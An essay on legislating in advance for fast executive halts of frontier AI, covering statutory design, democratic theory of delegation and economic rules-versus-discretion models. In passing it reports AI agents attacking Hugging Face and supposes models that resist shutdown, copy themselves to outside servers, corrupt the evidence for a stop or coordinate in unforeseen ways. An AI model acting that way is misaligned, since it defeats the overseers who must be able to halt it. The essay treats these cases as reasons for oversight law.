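# Authorizing rapid executive decisions about frontier AI in advance by statute

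## What it means to authorize a fast decision in advance

A government may have to stop a dangerous AI system within hours, but a legislature usually needs months or years to pass a law. One answer is pre-authorization, in which the legislature passes a statute in advance that empowers or obliges an official to act when a described event occurs. Governments have long legislated this way for insurrection, war and economic crisis. Lawmakers are now considering it for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time.

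Events in 2026 show that an AI attack can unfold much faster than Congress legislates. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over six days in July. Hugging Face shut the attackers out before it knew who had sent them, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own, according to legal scholar Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026). Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let an official order a shutdown. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill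 Switch Bill* (2026).

Other bills also made little progress. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer and none had reached the floor by mid-September. Congress can move quickly, but mostly to meet its own deadlines. The Pew Research Center counted 344 laws from the Congress of 2019–2021, 151 of which passed in the last two months of its two-year term. The executive branch can act within hours. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a government call to the AI company Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12, 2026, led to users losing access to a new model by about 10 p.m.

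### The parts of a pre-authorization

The United States already has many statutes of this kind. *National Emergency Powers* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes standby laws that lie "dormant until activated by the President". In 1973, a Senate committee compiled about 470 provisions giving the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, most of them standby laws.

An early example is the law on calling out the militia that Congress passed in 1792, as armed resistance to a whiskey tax was building. Its trigger, the condition that must hold before an official may or must use a power, was insurrection or invasion. The president was the decision-maker and the permitted measure was the use of the militia, but he first had to issue a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued one in August 1794, and when the insurgency continued, he took command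 of the troops.

The trigger and the decision-maker are harder to separate than they look. The Congressional Research Service describes an emergency as sudden, grave and in need of an immediate response, but also as dependent on perception, because somebody has to recognize it. For AI, Perez asks what evidence should be enough to justify a stop and whose knowledge should count in judging it. Both questions are hard to answer when the developer holds most of the evidence, and harder still if, as Perez warns, a capable system can corrupt the evidence on which the decision depends.

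The permitted measures might include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or shutting it off. Giving an official the power to order these measures does not create the means to carry them out. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. He then examined the cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. When AI had misled people or done economic or social damage, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening, but nobody had clear authority to use it. When AI had done physical harm or acted on its own, there was usually no means of intervening. A statute that only gives an official the power to act would therefore help most with deepfakes and fraud, and least with the autonomous systems that worry lawmakers. For those systems, it would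 also have to make developers build and maintain a way to stop them.

A power and any order made under it can have separate time limits. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the president impose wage and price controls for about three years and expired automatically in 1974. A sunset is a date like this, on which a power or an order ends unless the legislature renews it. An order can also end when a condition is met. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, set no end date when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. It lifted the order twenty months later, once it had specified the repairs each plane needed before flying again.

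The last two parts of the design are review and renewal. Review lets another body, usually a court and sometimes the legislature, examine the official's order. Renewal requires legislators to decide again whether the power should continue, once they know how the official has used it.

The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin held that emergencies lack enough "stability or recurrency to admit of their being dealt with according to rule". If so, a legislature cannot write a good trigger for one. The Congressional Research Service points to natural disasters as an exception, since standing relief programs do handle them by rule. The same is probably possible for some AI incidents but not others. Legislators can already describe a model that resists shutdown or copies itself to an outside server, but they cannot describe a danger that nobody has imagined. The harder they try to cover unimagined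 dangers, the vaguer the trigger becomes and the more of the decision they leave to the official.

### From the mandated halt to the open-ended power

Statutes differ in how much the legislature decides in advance. It decides the most in a mandated halt, where the statute requires a stop once the trigger occurs and leaves the official no choice. Suppose a law requires developers to take a model offline within an hour after an accredited laboratory confirms that the model has copied itself to an outside server. The legislature weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a halt when it voted, so nobody does so on the day. But the laboratory must still establish that the copying happened, so it faces the pressure that an official would have faced. Railways have long used rules of this type. Perez cites the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required a driver who ran over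 a detonator, a small warning charge clipped to the rail, to stop and to treat any silence that followed as a danger signal.

With a discretionary halt order, the official decides whether to suspend, restrict or shut down a system. For example, a law might let the head of a national AI safety office suspend a model for up to fourteen days on credible evidence that it gives usable help in making a pathogen. The official might suspend the model, require the developer to block questions about biology, or decide the evidence is too weak and do nothing. The FAA used this kind of order to ground the 737 MAX, acting on preliminary evidence within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause.

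A licensing regime forbids an activity unless an authority has permitted it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and takes the US regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power as templates. Under an AI version, a developer that finished a large model in March might have to wait until June for permission to offer it. Speed matters less under such a law than under one that relies on halt orders, because the model stays off, rather than running, until the authority decides. But if the law requires only that a model be "safe", the authority has more latitude than an official with a narrow halt power, and it uses that latitude on every model rather than only on the rare dangerous one.

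The extreme case is an open-ended emergency power, which lets the executive both declare the emergency and choose the response. A statute might, for example, let a president proclaim a "technological emergency" and take all necessary measures concerning computing facilities. That wording would cover both switching off a runaway model and seizing a political opponent's data center. American practice came close to this for much of the twentieth century. From Woodrow Wilson's time, a single proclamation of national emergency could activate every standby provision at once, until the National Emergencies Act of 1976 required presidents to specify which statutes they were using.

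Reporting duties do not belong on this scale. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in a comparison with American states. Officials learn of the danger quickly, but the duty to report gives them no power to halt the system. According to Perez, no American law written for AI gives them that power.

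### Statutes, agencies, executive orders and courts

Much of the law and nearly all of the recent controversy is American, so readers from elsewhere need a few terms. A statute is a law passed by Congress, and both chambers, the House and the Senate, must agree to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* explains. Once the president receives the bill, he or she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress has no comparable deadline and may take as long as it likes even to send the president a bill both chambers have passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval*.

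An agency, such as the FAA, is a standing body, usually within the executive branch, that carries out statutes. It has only the powers Congress gives it, and a grant of power to make binding decisions is called a delegation. The Constitution allows a delegation only if the statute also gives the agency some guidance, known as an intelligible principle.

An executive order is the president's written instruction to the executive branch. No legislature votes on it, so a president can issue one in a day and a successor can revoke it as quickly. It needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and two presidents of the early twentieth century disagreed about how firm that basis must be. Theodore Roosevelt thought a president could do anything the nation needed unless the law forbade it. His successor, William Howard Taft, thought every presidential power had to come from a specific grant or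 be fairly implied by one. Legislating in advance for an AI emergency is therefore a convenience on Roosevelt's view, but on Taft's, an official may have no power to act without a statute.

Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether an official stayed within the statute and the Constitution. Agency stop orders take effect without a judge's prior approval, and courts review them afterwards. Even a successful challenge may change little. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a district court blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed, reasoning that the injunction applied only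 to the first order and did not bar the department from issuing another.

### Lawful, legitimate, wise

People who argue over an emergency measure often confuse three questions. The first is whether the measure was lawful, meaning that the official had the power to take it and stayed within the limits of that power. The second is whether it was democratically legitimate, meaning that the people it binds had granted the authority for it through a process in which they had a fair say. The third is whether it was wise, given what the official could know at the time.

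Legitimacy is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats it as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions made within them, and distinguishes two uses of the word. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, calling an order legitimate when people have faith in it, whether from tradition, trust in the rulers or trust in its legality. In its normative use, the word refers to a standard that power must meet to be acceptable or justified. A survey showing that people accept a shutdown therefore does not show that they ought to.

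Abraham Lincoln's conduct in 1861 shows that an action's legality and its legitimacy can differ. With Congress out of session and the Southern states seceding, he blockaded their ports and enlarged the regular army by 22,714 men, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He told Congress that July that he had taken these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to a popular demand and a public necessity, and trusted it to ratify them. Congress later approved the increase in the armed forces. Any democratic authority Lincoln's measures had came partly from this later consent. Pre-authorization puts the consent first, so the official doesn't have to act in the hope of a later vote, but legislators have to consent to something they have not yet seen.

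An act can also be lawful but of doubtful legitimacy. Suppose an official shuts down a model under a trade statute written decades earlier by legislators who never considered AI. A court might find that the statute covers the shutdown, but it would be a stretch to say that the public's representatives had decided who should control such systems. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority for the June 2026 order against Anthropic "plausible" but found the facts behind it murky. His judgment answers the question of legality and leaves the other two open.

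President Donald Trump treated legality, wisdom and legitimacy as one question in September 2026. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already has tremendous power over AI companies, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The first remark is about wisdom and the second is about legality. Neither addresses legitimacy, which depends on whether voters or their representatives agreed to that use of the power. A well-drafted statute can settle most doubts about legality and can require evidence and consultation, though it cannot make an official wise. Its effect on legitimacy is contested.

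### Mistakes that are hard to undo

The stakes of that contest are higher for frontier AI because an error in either direction may be permanent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and no later order will retrieve every copy. Perez observes that even a model kept on its developer's servers can act through outside tools and services, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running at another. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar point about governments' ability to restrain AI at all. Its proposed regime would restrict the training of new models but permit the use of existing ones, on the premise that today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running them.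 On this reasoning, if an official waits for certainty, a halt order may come too late to contain the danger.

A shutdown also causes damage, because businesses build services on these models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that the proposal for a federal shutdown power immediately raised concerns about continuity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write its shutdown rules. The 2010 drilling halt shows how long such damage can last. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits for deepwater wells fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

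A short time limit on orders therefore protects against only some mistakes. A mistaken fourteen-day suspension will lapse, and most users will recover, though a hospital that relied on the model may be unable to wait that long. Nothing comparable limits the damage from a mistaken release. This difference favors stopping early if stopping is safe, but sometimes it is not. In July 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how crews must secure a train once it has stopped.

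## Political theory: when a statute can pass on democratic authority

Suppose a legislature votes today to let the director of a national AI safety office suspend any model that poses "a serious danger to public safety". In the debate, members talk about bioweapons and hacking. Three years later, rival electricity traders all use the same model, and engineers discover that its copies have learned to coordinate in ways that nobody foresaw and that could black out a region. The director orders a halt, which also cuts off hospitals and schools that use the model. The order is probably lawful, since a blackout endangers the public. It is less clear that voters, through the legislators who passed the statute, gave the director authority to make this decision.

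### The case against passing power on

The oldest argument against a legislature passing on its lawmaking power comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), he argued that a legislature gets its power from the people, who agree to obey laws made by particular persons in a particular way. In his view, that agreement gives the legislature only the power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so only the people can transfer the power to make laws to somebody else.

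English courts applied similar reasoning to merchants. In an 1815 case, a woman had entrusted hats to a ship's master to sell in the West Indies. He couldn't sell them there, so he passed them to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The court ruled against him because she had placed her trust in him personally. But an agent could pass a task on if the owner had expressly allowed it. Locke's conclusion is open to the same exception, because it depends on what the people agreed to, and they could adopt a constitution that lets the legislature delegate.

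Locke also thought that rulers should govern by published, standing laws and not by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", so that people know their duty and rulers know their limits. A mandated halt does well by this standard because a developer can read the trigger in advance. The director's order does badly because developers can learn little about what to avoid from the phrase "a serious danger to public safety", and because the order applies to one company.

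Still, applying any law takes judgment. Candeub (2021) concludes that delegation is a matter of degree, and Congress should make the big decisions and leave the executive the smaller ones needed to carry them out. In the blackout case, the big decision is arguably whether preventing a disaster justifies cutting off a model's innocent users. If the legislature settled that, the director only had to judge whether the trading behavior was dangerous enough, but if members never thought about the users, the director made both decisions without them.

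The political scientist Theodore Lowi was more concerned with what happens after the vote. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), he argued that under vague statutes, policy is set by bargaining between agencies and the best-organized interest groups, not by neutral experts. Lowi wanted courts to strike down delegations that lack clear standards, and he wanted the statutes that set up agencies to expire after five to ten years. Three years would give the largest AI developers plenty of time to negotiate with the safety office over what counts as a serious danger. By the time of the blackout scare, the working definition might reflect those negotiations more than the legislature's debate.

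The legal scholar David Schoenbrod blames the legislators themselves in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) and again in *Delegation and Democracy* (Schoenbrod, 1999). A specific law imposes visible burdens, so a legislator who votes on it will anger some constituents either way. With a vague law, the legislator can take credit for a popular goal and leave an agency to impose the burdens and take the blame. When constituents complain, the legislator can even help both sides of the same dispute, because nobody publishes a record of that help.

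As evidence, Schoenbrod points to a 1996 law that gave Congress a quick way to vote down new agency rules. In the law's first eighteen months, agencies issued thousands of rules, but the Senate voted on only one and the House on none. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because members may have been content with most of the rules, and Congress has since used the procedure more, canceling over a dozen rules in 2017 after the presidency changed parties.

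Schoenbrod's account of the incentives fits the AI case well, though. Every member could tell voters that they had acted against dangerous AI, and none had to vote on whether to cut off a hospital. Members could condemn the director for the disruption if there was a halt, and for negligence if there was a blackout. If he is right, the three-year gap hardly matters, because the legislature had already avoided the hard choice when it voted.

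### The case for delegation

Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*, argued instead that broad statutes make government more accountable, because they let policy follow the most recent election. Voters choose a president as well as a legislature, and a new president can change policy only where statutes leave room. If Congress fixed every detail, a new president would have to wait for Congress before doing much of what voters had asked for.

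Mashaw also doubts that the public learns much from specific votes. In passages that Schoenbrod quotes, Mashaw argues that people choose legislators for their general leanings, such as whether they favor labor or business, and that a vote on particular wording is a poor guide to those leanings because no single member controls a bill's wording. Detail can also hide things from the public. Mashaw notes that the Clean Air Act runs to hundreds of pages, and suspects that its technical parts are the most likely to surprise citizens.

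This is a good answer to the three-year gap. If voters have elected a new president in the meantime, the director works for someone with a more recent mandate than the legislature that passed the law. But a presidential election settles hundreds of issues at once, and few people will have based their vote on how to run an AI safety office. A president in a final term also won't face the voters again. The argument further depends on the president controlling the director. If the statute protects the director from dismissal to keep politics out of safety decisions, it weakens the link to the voters that Mashaw relies on.

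The philosopher Henry Richardson thinks officials need to do more than serve an elected president. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), he notes that statutes usually state their ends vaguely, and often state several that conflict. An agency therefore has to work out what the ends require as well as how to achieve them, and it may impose its own preferences on people who never agreed to them. To address this, Richardson would make the agency's work a continuation of public debate. The legislature would set the ends, and the agency would make them more specific in open proceedings where citizens can object and officials must give reasons.

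For the AI statute, that would mean doing most of the reasoning before any emergency. The safety office could propose a rule that "public safety" includes the power supply and that hospitals get a day's warning unless lives are at risk, then take comments and publish its reasons. Three years later, the director would apply a policy that the public had been able to contest, even though nobody had predicted the traders' model.

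Richardson and Mashaw both defend delegation, but they would judge some halts differently. If a president phones the director and demands a shutdown within the hour, without explanation, the order may satisfy Mashaw's test but would fail Richardson's. In *The Role of Politics in a Deliberative Model of the Administrative State*, which concerns agencies generally, Seidenfeld similarly criticizes the presidential-control model for failing to promote deliberation.

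### Acting first and asking afterwards

Locke himself thought that officials could sometimes act without legal authorization. His chapter on prerogative in the *Second Treatise of Government* gives the executive a "power of doing public good without a rule". Legislators cannot foresee every danger, he wrote, and a legislature is too large and too slow to deal with some of them. In his example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, although the law forbids it.

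On Locke's account, the director might have been entitled to stop the model without a statute, at least until the legislature could meet. A halt statute would then limit an existing power rather than grant a new one, and Locke says that people who limit prerogative by law take nothing that belonged to their rulers. His ban on transferring the power to make laws would not apply, because stopping a model is not making a law.

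Prerogative's weakness is that nobody can readily check whether the executive has used it well. Locke admits that there may be no judge on earth between a ruler and the people, who can then only "appeal to heaven", meaning resist. He also warns that good rulers set dangerous precedents, because worse successors claim the same latitude. For example, a director who rightly uses prerogative to stop a blackout makes it easier for a successor to use it against a model that embarrasses the government.

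Gross (2003) proposes the public as the missing judge. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, an official who thinks the law prevents them from averting a disaster breaks it and says so openly. The public, directly or through its representatives, then decides whether to punish the official through dismissal, prosecution or a lawsuit, or to approve the act, for instance by passing a law that protects the official from liability. Gross contrasts this with Locke, who relied on the people's general and unspoken consent in advance. Gross wants them to consent explicitly to a particular act after they know what happened.

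Gross would rather have officials break the law in an emergency than have legislators pass emergency powers, because such powers tend to spread. In Ireland, he notes, legislators passed special powers against terrorism, the police stretched them, and the public and the courts got used to it. The police then used the powers against ordinary criminals, and the legislature later wrote them into the general criminal law. Israeli officials came to use emergency back-to-work orders in labor disputes that were not urgent. Gross would expect the same of a halt statute, with officials applying the phrase "a serious danger to public safety" more broadly each year.

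Gross's proposal would at least let the public judge an actual halt instead of a hypothetical one. But it works badly for AI. A police officer who breaks the rules can often act alone, while the director can't switch off a model on a company's servers without the company's help. The company has good reason to refuse an order that the director admits is illegal. The threat of punishment may also make the director hesitate, as Gross intends. Hesitation is useful when an official is considering torture, his main example, but harmful when a region may lose power within hours.

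Gross's historical example also lacks the public confession that the model depends on. Thomas Jefferson believed that he had exceeded the Constitution when he bought Louisiana from France in 1803, and he thought Congress should ratify the purchase. But he admitted this in a private letter, not publicly.

### Keeping emergencies inside the law

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, objects that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may keep doing it, and might stir up public fear to keep their powers. He would rather plan for emergencies within the law, as the Roman Republic did. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, the republic's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator's term ended after six months. Ackerman reports that Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries and that none broke the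 time limit.

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino observed in *The Law of the Exception* (2004) that established democracies now rarely use emergency powers of this constitutional kind. These democracies more often follow what the two call a legislative model, in which the legislature passes an ordinary statute giving the executive special, temporary powers and then monitors their use. An elected assembly stays in charge throughout, although a temporary statute can easily become permanent.

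Legislators who authorize a halt in advance must vote before they know the facts, so supervision afterwards matters more, but statutes often provide for it badly. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound State*, reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic some state laws left every substantive decision to the governor and let legislators only continue or end the whole emergency. Weiss proposes a fast-track vote on the governor's policies. A comparable procedure for AI would let legislators keep a halt in place but exempt hospitals.

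Ackerman's own plan relies on a series of votes, each harder to win than the last. He designed it for terrorist attacks, after which a government may detain many people on thin evidence. The executive may act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature is not in session. Then the emergency ends unless a majority votes to extend it for two or three months. Each later extension lasts two months and needs a larger majority. In a chamber of 100 members, taking the first extension as two months, it would work like this:

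| Period | Support needed to continue | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 21 |

Each vote forces a public debate on whether the emergency is still necessary. An executive who will soon need the opposition's support also has a reason to use the powers gently. Legislators who voted yes in the first panic can later vote no without looking weak. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all the government's documents, so that the minority knows what it is voting on.

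Ackerman doesn't trust a careful definition of "emergency" to restrain a president by itself, because "lawyers are cheap" and a president can always find good ones to stretch the text. South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version of his plan. A majority can declare an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own.

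The scheme works well for the first weeks of an AI halt, because the director could act at once and legislators would vote on the actual case within days. It works less well later, because a model's dangerous ability doesn't fade the way panic after a terrorist attack does. After about six months, the developer could get the traders' model back into service by persuading only 21 of 100 members. Ackerman himself criticizes Poland's constitution for allowing only one extension of an emergency, whatever the conditions. His requirement of rising majorities suits broad emergency powers better than an order against a single system. If a model has to stay off for years, the legislature should pass an ordinary law about it.

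In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule replied that Ackerman distrusts legislators because they give in to panic, but needs the same legislators to adopt his restraints and leave them alone during the next panic. A constitution could protect the rising majorities from a frightened legislature, but Ackerman concedes that an American amendment is a "nonstarter" and suggests a statute instead, which a later Congress could change by ordinary legislation.

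### Whether statutes restrain anyone in a crisis

Vermeule goes further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), written with Eric Posner. They argue that statutes barely constrain an American president in a crisis. Congress acts late, knows less than the executive and fears being blamed for obstructing it, so it grants broad powers and seldom takes them back. In their view, laws that Congress passed in the 1970s to restrain presidents, including the National Emergencies Act, have done little, but politics does restrain them. Presidents need the public to believe them, so they may appoint people from the other party or submit to an outside inquiry to show good faith. If Posner and Vermeule are right, a president who wanted the traders' model turned off would have found some legal basis for it, and the careful drafting three years earlier made little difference.

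The Canadian legal theorist David Dyzenhaus takes the opposite view in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He agrees that governments create "black holes", where no law applies, and "grey holes", where the law applies in form but lets officials do as they like. He considers grey holes worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful. But he denies that either is inevitable. Legislators can set up bodies that can test the government's evidence, and judges can insist on fair procedures and reasons even when a statute is silent. One of his examples is a British tribunal for immigration cases involving national security, in which security-cleared lawyers could challenge secret evidence on behalf of the person affected. A similar tribunal with technical staff could examine the director's evidence within days of a halt.

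The best evidence on this dispute comes from the pandemic. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than one hundred countries and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often did check the executive's response. That counts against the strongest version of Posner and Vermeule's claim. But a pandemic lasts for months, which gives courts and legislatures time to react, while a halt order has much of its effect on the first day. The survey therefore gives reason to expect real review of whether a halt should continue, but little reason to expect that review before the halt begins.

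Tushnet, in *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008), argues that political controls can sometimes take effect sooner than legal ones and do more good. For example, a committee could question the director the next morning, while a judge was still reading the filings. Epstein (2023) also disputes Vermeule's account and credits the political side of American administrative law with keeping officials accountable and within the law. On both accounts, a statute can be useful even if no court enforces it, because it gives legislators and the press a standard to hold the director to.

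### When the authority carries over

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a legislature's authority extends to a halt the executive orders later. No author cited here proposes all four, and each condition has opponents.

The legislature must have been able to foresee the choice it was handing over, but not necessarily the AI ability that prompts the halt. A town that lets its fire chief pull down houses doesn't have to know where the next fire will start, but it should understand that the chief will destroy the homes of people who did nothing wrong. Legislators can likewise understand that the director will one day cut off innocent users on incomplete evidence. If they debated that and voted yes, they authorized the blackout halt in a meaningful sense. Gross would disagree, since he thinks people can properly approve such an act only once they know the facts. Locke, in his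 chapter on prerogative, rejects the condition for the opposite reason, because he thinks unforeseen cases are the ones that most need executive power.

The legislature must also have settled the ends in public, including roughly how much disruption it would accept to achieve them. Preventing a regional blackout fits any ordinary idea of public safety. If the director had instead halted the model because it was changing how people voted, some might call that influence a danger to the public too, but the legislature never decided whether an official should police political persuasion. Mashaw would reject this condition, since he is content to leave political choices to administrators who serve an elected president. Lowi and Schoenbrod would find it too weak, because a legislature can put a noble end in a statute and still avoid every hard choice. Richardson would accept it if the office could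 go on refining the ends in public.

Somebody must be able to hold the official to account. Mashaw gives this role to the president, Ackerman to the opposition in the legislature, and Dyzenhaus largely to the courts. Relying on the president alone is risky, because the president may have asked for the halt. Whoever reviews the decision will need a record, so the statute should require the director to write down the evidence and reasons when issuing the order. Schoenbrod would say that none of this replaces a vote by legislators. Posner and Vermeule would say that public opinion already holds officials to account and that legal checks add little.

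The legislature in office at the time of the halt must be able to shorten, narrow or extend an order without having to repeal the whole statute. Gross would want the legislature to approve each order, since the mere power to object allows it to stay silent, as Posner and Vermeule would predict it will.

The blackout halt could meet all four conditions even though nobody foresaw what the model would do, but the statute described at the start does not guarantee this. Its one vague phrase leaves open how much disruption is acceptable, and it does not require the director to give reasons or the legislature to look at the order.

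### Old majorities and new ones

The fourth condition also bears on the more general objection that pre-authorization lets an old majority rule a new one. Over three years, every seat in the US House of Representatives and at least a third of the Senate come up for election. Voters may have replaced members who voted for the halt power with members who oppose it.

In one sense this is true of every law. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Jefferson proposed that all laws lapse after nineteen years, his estimate of how long a generation stays in the majority. Madison replied that constant expiry would create uncertainty, and that people tacitly consent to the laws they leave in place. Schoenbrod rejects that kind of consent for delegated power. An agency's rule, unlike a bill, survives if either chamber does nothing. Because repeal is difficult, a new majority may be unable to remove the halt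 power even if it dislikes it.

The objection is strongest against the mandated halt, which otherwise fares best in this debate. The legislature makes the decision itself, as Locke and Schoenbrod would want, but it decides for people three years later who may see the matter differently, and no official can take their view into account. A discretionary order leaves more of the decision to a director who serves the president in office at the time. The more a legislature decides in advance, the less it leaves to its successors, unless it gives them a quick way to intervene. Some legislators will want to bind their successors because they expect them to lose their nerve, which economists study as a commitment problem.

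A sunset on the power itself answers much of the objection, because the new majority must then vote to keep it. Postell recommends sunsets for state emergency statutes so that governors cannot use old laws for emergencies that legislators never envisioned. Lowi's five to ten years would be a long time in AI, where new models can make a statute's assumptions outdated within months. A two-year limit would make every new Congress decide whether to renew the power. But a deadlocked Congress could let the power lapse by accident each time it came up for renewal, so the expiry date should fall well into each term, when members have had time to study the director's record and vote.

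## Economic models: fixed rules, discretion and limits on discretion

A legislature can require a halt in advance, let an official decide when the time comes, or let the official decide within limits. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for central banks. Their models show what a legislature gains and loses by deciding in advance, but they cannot establish whether a halt is legitimate.

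### Why a government may not keep its promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule. People act on what they expect the government to do later, and once they have acted, the plan that was best when the government announced it may no longer be the best one to carry out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

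One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will protect the area once enough houses stand there, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the levees. Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a drug, the public would gain from letting anyone make it, but a government that allowed this every time would soon have few inventions to share.

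A promise to halt a dangerous AI model is like a promise not to build levees. Suppose many hospitals and banks depend on one model, which has a 10 percent chance of becoming dangerous each year. If it becomes dangerous and the government leaves it running, the expected harm is $6 billion. A halt prevents that harm but costs $10 billion if customers have no backup system, or $3 billion if they do. Backups cost customers a total of $100 million a year.

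If customers expect a halt, they will buy backups, which save them $700 million a year on average. The government will then keep its promise to halt, because a $3 billion halt prevents $6 billion of harm. If customers expect the government to back down, they won't buy backups, and it will back down because a halt would cost $10 billion. Either expectation therefore comes true. The first outcome costs society $400 million a year on average, and the second costs $600 million. A statute mandating the halt can produce the better outcome if customers believe the halt will happen and have time to prepare. Otherwise, the statute forces a $10 billion halt to prevent $6 billion of harm.

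Developers may prefer the worse outcome because each customer they sign up without a backup makes a halt to their model less likely, much as each new house on a flood plain makes levees more likely.

### Whether reputation can replace a law

A government might instead keep its promises to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out when this is enough for a central bank. In their model, inflation is costly, but inflation that takes people by surprise has some benefits, such as lower unemployment and a smaller real value of government debt. The cost in each period is

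(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers that set the size of the cost and the benefit. If the bank takes expectations as given, its best choice is π = b/a. People can work this out too, so when the bank is free to choose, they expect b/a and nobody is surprised. The economy suffers the inflation and gets no benefit from it.

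| What the central bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a zero-inflation rule that people trusted | 0 | b/a | −b²/2a |
| Keeps the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses freely, as everyone foresees | b/a | b/a | b²/2a |

Breaking the rule therefore gives the bank a gain of b²/2a today. In Barro and Gordon's example, people respond by distrusting the bank for one period, and the bank loses b²/2a in that period. Because the bank values the future a little less than the present, the later loss always counts for slightly less than the gain, so reputation alone cannot sustain a rule of zero inflation.

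Reputation can sustain a looser rule. If the bank discounts the next period at a rate r, the strictest rule it will keep allows inflation of r/(2 + r) times the free-choice level. With a decision every year and a discount rate of 5 percent, that is about 2 percent of the free-choice level, so reputation keeps inflation almost as low as a law would. If the bank made the decision only once every ten years, the figure would be about 24 percent.

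AI halts are probably closer to the second case. A government may rarely face a serious one, and the official who backs down may have left office before the next one arises. The pressure to back down would also be greatest for the most widely used models, just as Barro and Gordon expect more inflation when a war or a supply shock makes surprise inflation more valuable. Their earlier paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), describes discretion as a rule that guarantees nothing about the government's future behavior. By that definition, a statute that merely permits a halt gives customers no reason to buy backups.

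Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends the argument to the regulation of banks, a field in which Congress adopted mandatory capital triggers in 1991.

### Making an exception costly

A rigid rule works badly in cases nobody foresaw. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, which keeps expected inflation low. But such a banker will do too little to help the economy after a severe shock, so the government keeps the power to override the banker but incurs a penalty for using it. After small shocks an override isn't worth the penalty, and the banker acts freely. After very large ones the banker gives way just enough to avoid an override. In Lohmann's model, the best penalty is above zero but low enough that the government would sometimes accept it.

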